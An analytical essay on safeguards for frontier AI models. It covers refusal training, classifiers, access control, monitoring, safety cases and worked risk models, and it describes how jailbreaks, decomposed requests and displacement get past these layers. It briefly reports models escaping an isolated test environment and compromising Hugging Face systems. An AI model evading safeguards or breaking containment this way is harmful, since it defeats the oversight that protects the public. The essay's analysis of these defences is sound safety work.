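# Safeguards on deployed AI models as the main route to responsible use: what they achieve and where they fail

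## The claim, and the measures it relies on

Safeguards on an AI model are the measures its developer uses to stop, limit or detect harmful use. A developer can train the model itself to decline certain requests. It can also add safeguards outside the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, rules about who may hold an account, and staff who investigate suspicious activity. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) use several of these safeguards at once, and their case for continuing to build stronger models relies heavily on them.

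The dangers are misuse and misalignment. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to cause harm, for instance to break into a hospital's computers or make a weapon. Misalignment is a model pursuing aims or taking actions that its developer and user did not intend. Refusals and account rules mainly target misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, reports in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that automated detection can help against both.

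Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the fullest statement of the case for relying on safeguards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the choices of builders and governments set the odds of an AI disaster, which are not fixed like those of a dice roll. In Amodei's view, whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and how well the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model also depends, in this view, on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei grants that good choices cannot bring the risk to zero, but says they can make it "very small".

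Amodei therefore concludes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. Only the third depends on how well safeguards work. The first two could hold even if safeguards worked badly, but they would then be reasons to accept a large risk and would not show that the risk is small. Amodei treats the third reason as decisive, adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He argues for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, rather than halting development or continuing at full speed.

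One company's precautions do not protect anyone from another company's model. Amodei's answer is that Anthropic publishes its safety techniques, recruits choose it because of them, and competitors copy what attracts recruits. The evidence for this "Race to the Top" is Amodei's own experience of hiring. Candidates who turned down other firms told them which practice had decided their choice, and those firms then took an interest in it.

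OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, makes a similar case in more operational terms. It describes layered defences across three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported, and outside parties test the most capable models before public release. After an incident in July 2026, the company had concluded that it needed layers because isolated computing environments could not contain highly capable models on their own.

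Some people who do not sell models also support the claim. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (September 2026), David Stiefel, who directs biological policy at the non-profit, discussed an Anthropic report on attempts to misuse its models. Anthropic said it had disrupted every case in the report. Stiefel concluded that the risks remain manageable because companies and governments are investing in safeguards, and that they will stay manageable if safeguards grow along with the technology. It is far from certain that safeguards will do so. His evidence also consists only of attempts that Anthropic noticed, so it cannot show how many Anthropic missed.

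### One request, layer by layer

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey that Isabella Duan and colleagues published in August 2026, sorts current practice into three levels. At the model level, developers filter the training data and train the model further afterwards. At the deployment level, they monitor use and control access. At the governance level, they evaluate the model before release and use the results to help set release conditions and design the other safeguards. The survey covers extreme misuse by non-state actors, chiefly through cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

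Suppose a student with some university biology wants a commercial chatbot's help to make a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of exchanges over weeks or months, so the safeguards would have many chances to interrupt the project.

Developers can first apply a safeguard when they assemble the text a model will learn from. If they remove the material most relevant to weapons, the finished model has less to pass on. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could exploit safety techniques, states that a model cannot produce information absent from this first stage of training unless someone teaches it later or supplies it in the conversation. That last exception limits the safeguard, because a user can paste in a scientific paper and a model with web search can fetch one.

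Filtering is also hard to do well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits work on training data with producing strong safeguards, but describes the experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also lists misclassified documents, damage to data quality and the large number of languages on the web as difficulties. In biology, the knowledge that could help the student also supports vaccine development, so a developer who removes enough of it to hinder the student may end up with a poor assistant for vaccine researchers.

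If the model has the knowledge anyway, the next safeguard the student faces is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. This happens in post-training, when a developer tunes an already knowledgeable model to follow instructions and preferences. Refusal training can handle a student who simply asks, but it is much weaker against a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are reusable and work on most harmful requests in a domain, because a weapons project raises many questions and the student needs answers to most of them. Anthropic later wrote that when it first committed to its stricter standard, universal jailbreaks were widely accessible and almost anyone could use them.

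Developers have therefore added classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block or flag harmful ones. Anthropic's classifiers check both requests and answers during the conversation and cut off information that the student would need. A successful jailbreak now has to get past both the model's training and the classifier. But a classifier that blocks the student's question about a toxin will sometimes block a toxicologist's too. A legitimate request that a safeguard blocks is called a false positive. A developer can usually reduce false positives by letting more harmful content through, or catch more harmful content by accepting more false positives.

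Access control screens users rather than text, limiting a model or capability to people who are approved or identified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions "Know-Your-Customer" screening, a practice familiar from banking, as one form of it. A student with no laboratory or employer to vouch for the work might never get access to the most capable biology tools. Developers also use access control to loosen restrictions, which undoes some of the harm their classifiers cause. Anthropic lifts its real-time classifiers for certain customers after checking by hand that the organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and keeps its information secure. It also runs a verification programme for cybersecurity professionals whose ordinary work, such as looking for software vulnerabilities, would otherwise be restricted.

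Attackers could also abuse the exemptions given to trusted users. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report lists this among the possible routes of attack, though the company considers it unlikely to succeed. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked access keys, particularly those of exempt organisations.

The last layer applies once the student has got some answers. Monitoring means reviewing past use of the model to find harmful activity that the live filters missed. Nobody is waiting for a reply, so Anthropic can use more powerful classifiers than would be practical during a conversation. If they find harmful activity, the developer can ban the account, repair the filter or inform the authorities. Anthropic also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. It estimates that it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that a flaw requiring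 new techniques takes weeks to months to fix.

If a project takes months, a ten-day repair may well come in time. It does not stop a person who needed one good answer and already has it, and Anthropic concedes that its protection is lower where a small amount of guidance is enough. Bans are also limited, because a banned user can open another account unless the developer checks identities.

Developers do not present any of these layers as sufficient alone. The combination is usually called defence in depth, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as several independent and overlapping layers, so that others still work when one fails. The report compares this to controlling infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together cut infections substantially. The benefit depends largely on the layers being independent. If whatever gets the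 student past the refusal training also gets past the classifier, the second layer adds little protection. The report's definition also includes measures outside the AI companies, such as controls on the reagents for a biological attack, which would still hinder the student if every safeguard on the model failed.

### Evaluations and capability thresholds

Heavy safeguards cost money and annoy customers, so developers reserve the strictest for models that seem to need them. They identify these models through evaluations before release. Some evaluations measure what the model can do. Others use red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to defeat the safeguards in order to find weaknesses. For misuse, the key measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model's help than with other available tools.

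Developers use the results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for the student's case, CBRN-3, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a first-tier model offers little more than a search engine does, and a second-tier model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A third-tier model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full production cycle without human intervention. In cybersecurity, the third tier includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided.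 OpenAI counts a single incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

These definitions need a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects the result. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report measures added harm against the tools of 2023. Some companies instead measure how much a new model adds to the risk from models already available. By that measure, risk could grow through a long series of small increases, none of which looks dangerous on its own. A fixed year avoids this problem but is less useful for judging what withholding a particular model would achieve today.

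Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A poor test score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a good score on a proxy test does not prove the ability exists, and users may later get more out of a model than testers did. OpenAI therefore treats its measurements as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and has treated models as over a threshold when it could not show they were under it.

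Once a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, its developer can no longer argue that it is too weak to be dangerous and must argue instead that the safeguards hold. The title of one essay describes this shift: *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. The shift is well advanced. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. EconoTimes reported that by November OpenAI had rated both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.

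A developer in this position needs something like a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated use. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report is such an argument, and the company is frank in it about how soft the standard is. It wrote that nobody could yet reliably quantify the risk of AI-assisted CBRN attacks, so it set out to identify the most likely paths to harm and place "significant obstacles" on them. It considered stricter readings of its own policy that would require it to guard against every path or stop every attempt, but rejected them as disproportionate. This is a defensible way to manage a risk nobody can measure, but it leaves Anthropic writing the rule, interpreting it and judging its own compliance.

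### From GPT-2 to ASL-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November. In 2020 it offered the successor, GPT-3, as a hosted service. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and got text back, but the model stayed with the company. Most current safeguards depend on hosting, which lets the developer see requests, filter them and close the accounts behind them. In 2023 companies began to make commitments about models they had not yet built. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic published the first version of its own that September. OpenAI (2025) dates its Preparedness Framework to December 2023. A UK government paper on emerging safety practices described the common logic, in which developers specify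 risk thresholds in advance, commit to mitigations at each, and are prepared to pause if those are not in place. Anthropic first applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model was over the CBRN-3 threshold, but it could not rule that out.

### Three conditions

"Good safeguards make a halt unnecessary" is too broad to test in one go. For the claim to hold, three narrower things have to be true:

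1. Serious harm passes through deployed systems that the developer controls.
2. Safeguards cost attackers more than they can or will pay, at a tolerable cost to legitimate users.
3. Developers keep the safeguards running, and withhold a model when they fall short.

Classifiers, monitoring and bans work only when people use the model through the developer's computers. With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and alter, a user can leave out the classifier and train away the refusals. A thief who copies a company's weights can do the same. Safeguards on public access also can't prevent harm that a model causes before it has any users. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), an incident in July began in internal tests of hacking ability, for which the company had reduced the safeguards. Its models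 got out of their isolated environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Supporters of the claim can reply that the most dangerous abilities appear first in models that a few companies control, and that a head start is worth having even if it is temporary. OpenAI makes a similar argument about cybersecurity. It describes the present as a brief "defender's window", in which people can find and fix weaknesses before the ability to exploit them spreads. On this view, the first condition doesn't have to hold permanently, but it must hold long enough for people to make the repairs.

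The second condition concerns the burden a safeguard puts on attackers and on legitimate users. A safeguard that skilled people can break with enough work can still meet the condition if the people who want to do harm lack the skill or patience, so the useful evidence is how many hours, how much money and how many failed attempts a break takes. A result for amateurs is weak evidence about a state, because a government has a far larger budget than the student. The safeguard's value also depends on what the attacker gains from the model. If the model adds little to a textbook and a search engine, a strong safeguard on it prevents little harm. If a cheaper unguarded model would do nearly as well, the attacker need only spend the time and money it takes to use that one. The developer decides how much burden on legitimate users is tolerable, but users like the toxicologist whose question was blocked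 bear it.

The third condition concerns how companies behave, so no technical test can settle it. A classifier has no effect in a system where the company has left it off. Strict filters also send paying customers to competitors, and Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", despite the hope placed in a race to the top. OpenAI's governance framework forbids release when the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, makes recommendations that senior management can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating such decisions before a release.

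The companies can also change their rules. Anthropic revised its scaling policy in February 2026. In August eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered its safety rulebook outdated and was rewriting it. A revision may be sensible, since rules from 2023 can be a poor fit for the models of 2026, or it may be a way out of a promise that has become hard to keep. Readers can seldom tell which from the wording. Cases where a company kept to its rules at a disadvantage to itself are better evidence. OpenAI says, for example, that it held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

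## How safeguards are meant to reduce harm: a worked model

A classifier test ends in a percentage, and a red-teaming exercise ends in a number of hours. To claim that a model's risk is low, a developer has to turn such figures into an estimate of harm in the world. The usual way is to multiply. For one kind of attack over one year:

*expected harm = number of attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × added chance of success from the model's help × damage per success*

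Expected harm is the average harm across all the ways the year could go, weighted by how likely each is. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths has the same expected harm as the certainty of a thousand deaths, although few people would treat the two alike.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method from industries such as nuclear power, where analysts break the path to an accident into steps, ask experts for a range of values at each step, and combine the ranges by simulating many cases. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does the same kind of multiplication for each route of attack, subtracts the harm that attackers would do without AI, and adds up the routes. It then scales the result by how freely people can access the model. A public hosted service counts as 1, vetted access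 counts as less, and open weights can count as more.

The model's inputs are much less certain than its arithmetic. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and their other values for cybercrime are only illustrative. They found too little evidence to set a figure for biological weapons. The model is therefore better for working out what a safeguard could change than for predicting deaths or financial losses.

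Refusal training and classifiers lower the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards. Bounties and repairs keep that chance from rising as people find new jailbreaks. Identity checks, bans and the fear of a police report lower the number of attempts. Filtering the training data lowers the added chance of success, as does access control when a developer reserves its most capable model for vetted users. Monitoring after the fact can stop an attempt partway if somebody acts on the findings; otherwise it mostly helps against later attempts.

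No safeguard on the model changes the damage per success, which depends on things like vaccines, hospital capacity and how well companies have secured their networks. Evaluations before release help the developer estimate the terms but don't change any of them.

AI can raise all the terms at once. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, and in seven of them total risk was higher when attackers used the AI of the time. More attackers, more attempts, higher odds of success and greater damage all contributed, and no single factor dominated. A developer who tested only whether its model makes an attack more likely to succeed would miss the extra attempts.

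### From red-teaming hours to a safety case

The easiest safety case to make is that the added chance of success is close to zero. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case: the model isn't capable enough to be worth misusing. A control safety case relies on the safeguards instead.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out how a developer should assess its safeguards. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether all this is enough. The institute wants outsiders to gather the evidence or at least check it. It asks for safeguards that stop harmful answers, safeguards that keep attackers off the system, and arrangements to maintain both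 over time. The principles don't cover protection against theft of the model.

These steps don't establish how many hours of resistance make a model safe enough. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the institute, try to answer that question for an imaginary developer. They model a novice attacker who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on the project.

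The imaginary developer gives a red team a representative set of harmful requests and records how long each tester takes to get answers. Graders score every answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as the unguarded model's). Bans would disrupt the exercise, so testers keep their accounts, but each offence that would have led to a ban adds to their recorded time. A separate team determines how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks.

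The result is a curve of time spent against requests fulfilled, and Clymer and colleagues feed it into a version of the risk model built on time. Yearly risk is

*a × D × average of p(t)*

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage per success, and *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*. The average runs over how long different people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates this risk with the guarded model and again with no model, and the difference is the uplift. The safeguards enter as a delay. If an attacker loses time *e* to evading them, then

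*p*(guarded, *t + e*) = *p*(unguarded, *t*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice using an unguarded model has a 4% chance of success after 30 days of work and a 10% chance after 60. If the novice has to spend 30 of the 60 days evading safeguards, only 30 days of useful work remain, and the chance of success falls from 10% to 4%. The safeguards have cut the expected harm from that person by 60%, even though they can be broken.

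In the safety case, the developer then claims that the model keeps expected harm below a fixed threshold. The developer supports this by arguing that novices following one known route are the only serious danger, that the tests err on the side of overstating the risk, that staff will correct any dangerous weakness within a month, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

The one-month figure is arbitrary, but Clymer and colleagues test whether it is short enough by simulating a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because attackers need time to finish their projects. A developer who reacts within one month has two months to spare. Clymer and colleagues assume that the jailbreak doesn't change the rate of attempts, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is public and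 people are talking about it.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs and say that some of its assumptions are false. Their remedy is to choose values that overstate the risk, though overdoing this will cause false alarms and needless work for the developer. The argument also depends on about ten claims that each need their own evidence. If each had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all ten were true would be only about 60%. This limits how much confidence the case can give, but it doesn't imply a 40% chance of disaster, because a claim can be false without the risk crossing the threshold. Murray and colleagues add that simple ways of combining such claims often rely on doubtful assumptions of independence.

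The example gives the least attention to the claim that safeguards will stay in place. Its evidence is the developer's own procedures and the lack of any outsider likely to remove the safeguards, but insiders can switch them off too. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described an eleven-month lapse of this kind.

Real safety arguments have a similar structure to the worked model but lack its numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) goes through the ways a person might get sustained help with a known chemical or biological weapon, gives reasons why each is difficult, and concludes that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk is "very low but not negligible". A reader can dispute the reasons, but without a figure for any of the terms, it is hard to say what observation would show the conclusion to be wrong.

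### One thousand attempts

The numbers in this example are invented, but they can show which assumptions matter. For simplicity, suppose 1,000 people each try once in a year to get a model's help with an attack. Refusals stop 90% of the attempts, and a classifier stops 95% of the rest.

| Invented case | Working | People who get help |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | everyone gets through | 1,000 |
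| The two layers fail independently | 1,000 × 10% × 5% | 5 |
| 20 of the 100 who pass the refusals hold a reusable jailbreak that also defeats the classifier | 20 + (80 × 5%) | 24 |
| The same jailbreak works for only one month of the year | 1.7 + (98.3 × 5%) | 6 to 7 |
| The layers are independent, but one in ten of the 995 people blocked moves to an unprotected model | 5 + (995 × 10%) | about 105 |

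If the help adds two percentage points to a person's chance of carrying out the attack, the unguarded model causes 20 extra attacks a year. With independent layers, the model causes 0.1 extra attacks a year, or one every ten years.

That low figure depends on the classifier doing as well against people who have already beaten the refusals as it does against everyone else. With the shared jailbreak it does worse against them, and the number who get help rises from 5 to 24. The classifier would still score 95% in a test on ordinary attempts, but it now stops only 76 of the 100 people who reach it. Raising its score to 99% would cut the number who get help from 5 to 1 in the independent case, but only from 24 to about 21 in the shared-jailbreak case.

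The two layers' failures are likely to overlap somewhat. People who get past the refusals are more skilled and persistent than average, and the same company usually builds both layers. Anthropic's classifiers are themselves language models, so a trick that works on the main model may well work on them too. Yet Anterola and colleagues' estimate for cyberattacks multiplies the chances of success at successive stages and does not account for correlation between them.

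A second check adds protection only if it examines what the first one missed. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a probe that needs little computation screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic reports that this system had the lowest rate of successful attacks of anything it had tested and added little computation. But the stronger classifier never examines an exchange that the probe lets through, so the developer gets no second chance to catch it.

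Overlap can also help the defender. Anthropic found that many of the jailbreaks its testers discovered exploited overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for one jailbreak may also block others that nobody has found yet.

#### How fast the repair comes

In the invented example, fixing the shared jailbreak within a month removes most of its effect, because only one or two people use it to get past the refusals before it stops working. In a related forecast in 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

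Even access on one day in ten would give someone with a 90-day project nine days, which is easily enough time to ask dozens of questions. The forecast is reassuring mainly if the person needs to keep coming back with new problems as the laboratory work goes wrong. Anthropic thinks they probably would, but isn't certain.

So far the forecast has held up better for public jailbreaks than for private ones. As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no publicly known universal jailbreak of its strengthened classifiers since their launch the previous May. But the jailbreaks that its bounty hunters and outside testers found privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". Anthropic had also scaled back its after-the-fact monitoring because staff could rarely act on the results. That left it more dependent on outsiders to report jailbreaks, and it had raised its top bounty to $45,000.

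Detection may be getting faster. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that an automated red-teaming system took 24 to 48 hours to match or beat the best human submissions from bounties that had run for weeks or months. A developer can use such a system to find weaknesses before release. Attackers who build a similar system would also save time, so the gain for defenders depends on who finds a weakness first and how quickly the developer fixes it.

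Clymer and colleagues concede that a one-month response is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale damage within days, and they leave that problem open. So their method suits a long biological project much better than a fast cyberattack.

#### Where the blocked people go

In the last case in the table, the developer's safeguards work as designed, but about 95% of the people who receive help get it from someone else's model. Criminologists call this kind of shift displacement, as when a burglar moves on from a house with an alarm to the one next door.

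The unprotected model is probably weaker, which reduces the harm, but not necessarily by much. It helps twenty times as many people as the guarded model, so it causes more harm in total unless its help leads to less than a twentieth as much harm per person. Perfect safeguards on the stronger model would block only the remaining 5 people, and some of them would switch to the weaker model.

The safeguards are still worth keeping in this example, because nine out of ten blocked people give up, which cuts the number who get help from 1,000 to about 105. But the one-in-ten share who don't give up is an invented figure, and the real share probably varies with the attacker. An impulsive teenager may stop at the first refusal, while a determined group will try every model it can find. The quality of safeguards differs widely between providers, and nobody can enforce safeguards on a downloaded open-weight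 model.

The developers acknowledge that they depend on one another. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's statement that its framework protects society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", and Anthropic's description of safety as a collective action problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* therefore gives two assessments. "Marginal" risk is what Anthropic's models add to the risk from everyone else's. "Absolute" risk is what the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Neither would be 105 in the example, because the marginal figure leaves out the people whom other models help, and the absolute figure assumes that the unprotected model doesn't exist.

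### When harmful and harmless requests are the same

These calculations depend on harmful attempts being recognisable in principle. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that they often aren't. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may say only that a project deadline is near and the details are attached. The harm is in the attachment, which the model is not given. To be sure of refusing phishing emails, the model would have to refuse all requests to write emails, including legitimate ones.

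Better training can't solve this, because the request doesn't contain the information that separates the criminal from the office worker. Suppose 10,000 people ask for the same email and 10 of them are criminals. A filter that uses only the text must either let all 10 criminals through or block 9,990 honest people. It can do better only by using other information, such as who the user is or what they have asked before.

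A person can divide a harmful project into parts that each look like ordinary work, and many of those parts are ordinary work. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about biology, where most of the questions involved in developing a weapon are ordinary bioengineering questions. Similarly, a model that refuses to write falsehoods can still help a propagandist, who asks it for an accurate summary of a true story and adds the misleading context later.

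In the worked example, these cases add to the number of people who get help, but they aren't recorded as jailbreaks or other safeguard failures because nobody has bypassed a safeguard. A red team can also miss them if it tries to get forbidden answers when the real attacker needs only permitted ones. Anthropic lists seemingly innocent questions among the possible routes to a weapon, but considers significant help by that route unlikely because its classifiers' design limits such tactics. Broad filters can limit them in a narrow field, but block more legitimate work as the field widens.

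The argument has limits, some of which Narayanan and Kapoor state themselves. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user intends, so a model can reasonably refuse every request for them. O'Keefe's *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to their essay, concludes that some measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. That seems right, and it fits the risk model. Detailed instructions for the hardest step in making a weapon have few innocent readers, so a developer can block them with little harm to anyone else, whereas blocking general laboratory advice would affect many innocent readers.

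Phishing also suits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because the model does so little of the crime. An AI agent that carries out a whole break-in has to work with the target's actual systems, which give it much more evidence of what is going on. Even then, a hired security tester and a thief may give it the same instructions, leaving it without evidence of whether the owner agreed.

Narayanan and Kapoor see more promise in reviewing whole accounts after the fact than in judging each request as it arrives. An account may contain hundreds of requests, and an investigator can compare them with an attack that has already happened. This recovers some of the missing context if the developer reviews the accounts and the user hasn't spread the work over several companies' models.

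### Raising costs and buying time

Defenders of safeguards can grant most of this, since they claim only to make misuse too slow and difficult for most attackers. In Clymer and colleagues' model, even a jailbreak that eventually works takes days that the novice might not be willing to spend. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argues that all models are vulnerable in principle, but that developers can make attacks very hard in practice.

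The work needed to jailbreak a model matters only if each attacker has to do it. Fifty hours of skilled work is a serious obstacle for a novice, but if one expert does it and posts the result, others can use it with almost no effort. CNAS therefore wants officials to judge a jailbreak by how many people can obtain it, as well as by how many requests it works on, whether it keeps working through long tasks, and how dangerous the unlocked material is.

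Safeguards also give other people time to reduce the damage from an attack or its chance of success, as in OpenAI's "defender's window". In the worked example, halving the damage per success halves the expected harm from all 105 people, including the 100 who went to the unprotected model. No safeguard on the original model can do that. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. For phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of malicious addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

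Safeguards on a model don't fund these defences or require anyone to install them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the rest of society bears much of the expense, while the developer earns the revenue. The reply is also stronger for some dangers than for others. A software company with a few months' warning can find and fix many flaws in its software. Anthropic considers robust defences against biological and chemical weapons much harder to build than defences against cyberattacks, and warns that a biological or chemical attack might come with no early signs. A few months' delay helps less against these weapons, because vaccines, protective equipment and better ventilation take years to put in place.

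## Developers' own tests of classifiers, and the cost to legitimate users

Developers have published figures for how often their classifiers miss harmful requests and block legitimate ones. Anthropic has described two generations of its system in enough detail for readers to tell where its figures come from and which ones can be considered together.

### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic starts with a list of plain-language rules, which it calls a constitution, naming the kinds of content a classifier should block or allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons. The forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The allowed list includes naming common medications and explaining school chemistry. Without the allowed list, a classifier could easily learn to treat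 all chemistry as suspect.

A classifier learns from labelled examples, which Anthropic generates with a "helpful-only" language model, one that has not been trained to refuse. This model writes requests under each heading, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic adds versions of these examples that are translated, reworded or disguised in the style of known jailbreaks, along with harmless conversations collected from contractors. It then trains an existing language model on the whole set to score new text for harmfulness.

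When a new danger appears, staff can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. In 2025 Anthropic reported that making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. In one trial, staff trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of a red-teaming exercise. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of harmless advanced biology questions that the classifier blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

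The first version of the system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Classifying answers was harder because users see an answer while the model is still writing it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, the classifier estimated the chance that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if that estimate passed a set threshold.

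### The 2025 version

The best-known results for the first version come from two different systems. Sharma and colleagues had people attack a prototype, then tested a successor that needed less compute against automatically generated attacks.

To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to extract answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons. About 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from about 3,200 to 7,400. An answer passed if it contained at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. When the graders required full detail, the best tester passed on six questions across all their reports. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a commercial product.

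The successor had smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. It blocked over 95% of attacks of kinds Anthropic had kept out of the training examples, compared with 14% for a model that had only refusal training. It refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, or 19 in a sample of 5,000, and refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This system had faced only automated tests. Human red teams had attacked the earlier system, which resisted them for thousands of hours but refused nearly half of ordinary traffic.

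Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed, using a random sample of prompts from testers who were trying hard to get past the safeguards. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a helpful-only model. This figure is low because many testers had altered the questions so much that even that model gave no useful answer. The classifiers accounted for most of the reduction from there. Refusal training lowered the success rate only to 14%, while adding a classifier on requests lowered it to 2%, and adding a second one on answers lowered it to 0.5%.

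To illustrate how these results relate to real harm, Sharma and colleagues treated the best tester's six out of ten as an attacker's chance of getting a detailed answer at any one step of a weapons project. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step project is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. This calculation probably overstates the protection safeguards provide, because a person who fails at a step can try again, and someone with a little training needs help with only some of the steps.

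### Paying people to break it

The testers in these exercises worked for bounties. A bounty programme lets a developer see what a determined person does after the first attempt fails, which a fixed set of attacks can't show. Anthropic scales the payment by how many of its questions a jailbreak gets the model to answer, so a universal jailbreak earns the most.

After the invited exercise, Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. A skilled tester who won the top bounty of $26,000 in 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. The challenge used an earlier classifier than the ones Anthropic deployed. The deployed ones were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, and Anthropic warned that they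 might be easier to break.

Fifty hours may overstate or understate what a real attacker would need. Anthropic's graders told testers whether their answers had passed, and testers needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback on the sixth question. An amateur trying to make a weapon wouldn't have this feedback and may not notice that an answer is wrong. Answers from successful jailbreaks also tended to be less detailed than those from an unguarded model. But testers could move on as soon as an answer passed, and they knew the most they could earn. A group that values the answers at more than $26,000 has reason to work longer, or to pay a jailbreaker more than Anthropic does. Anthropic said it would watch black markets for that reason.

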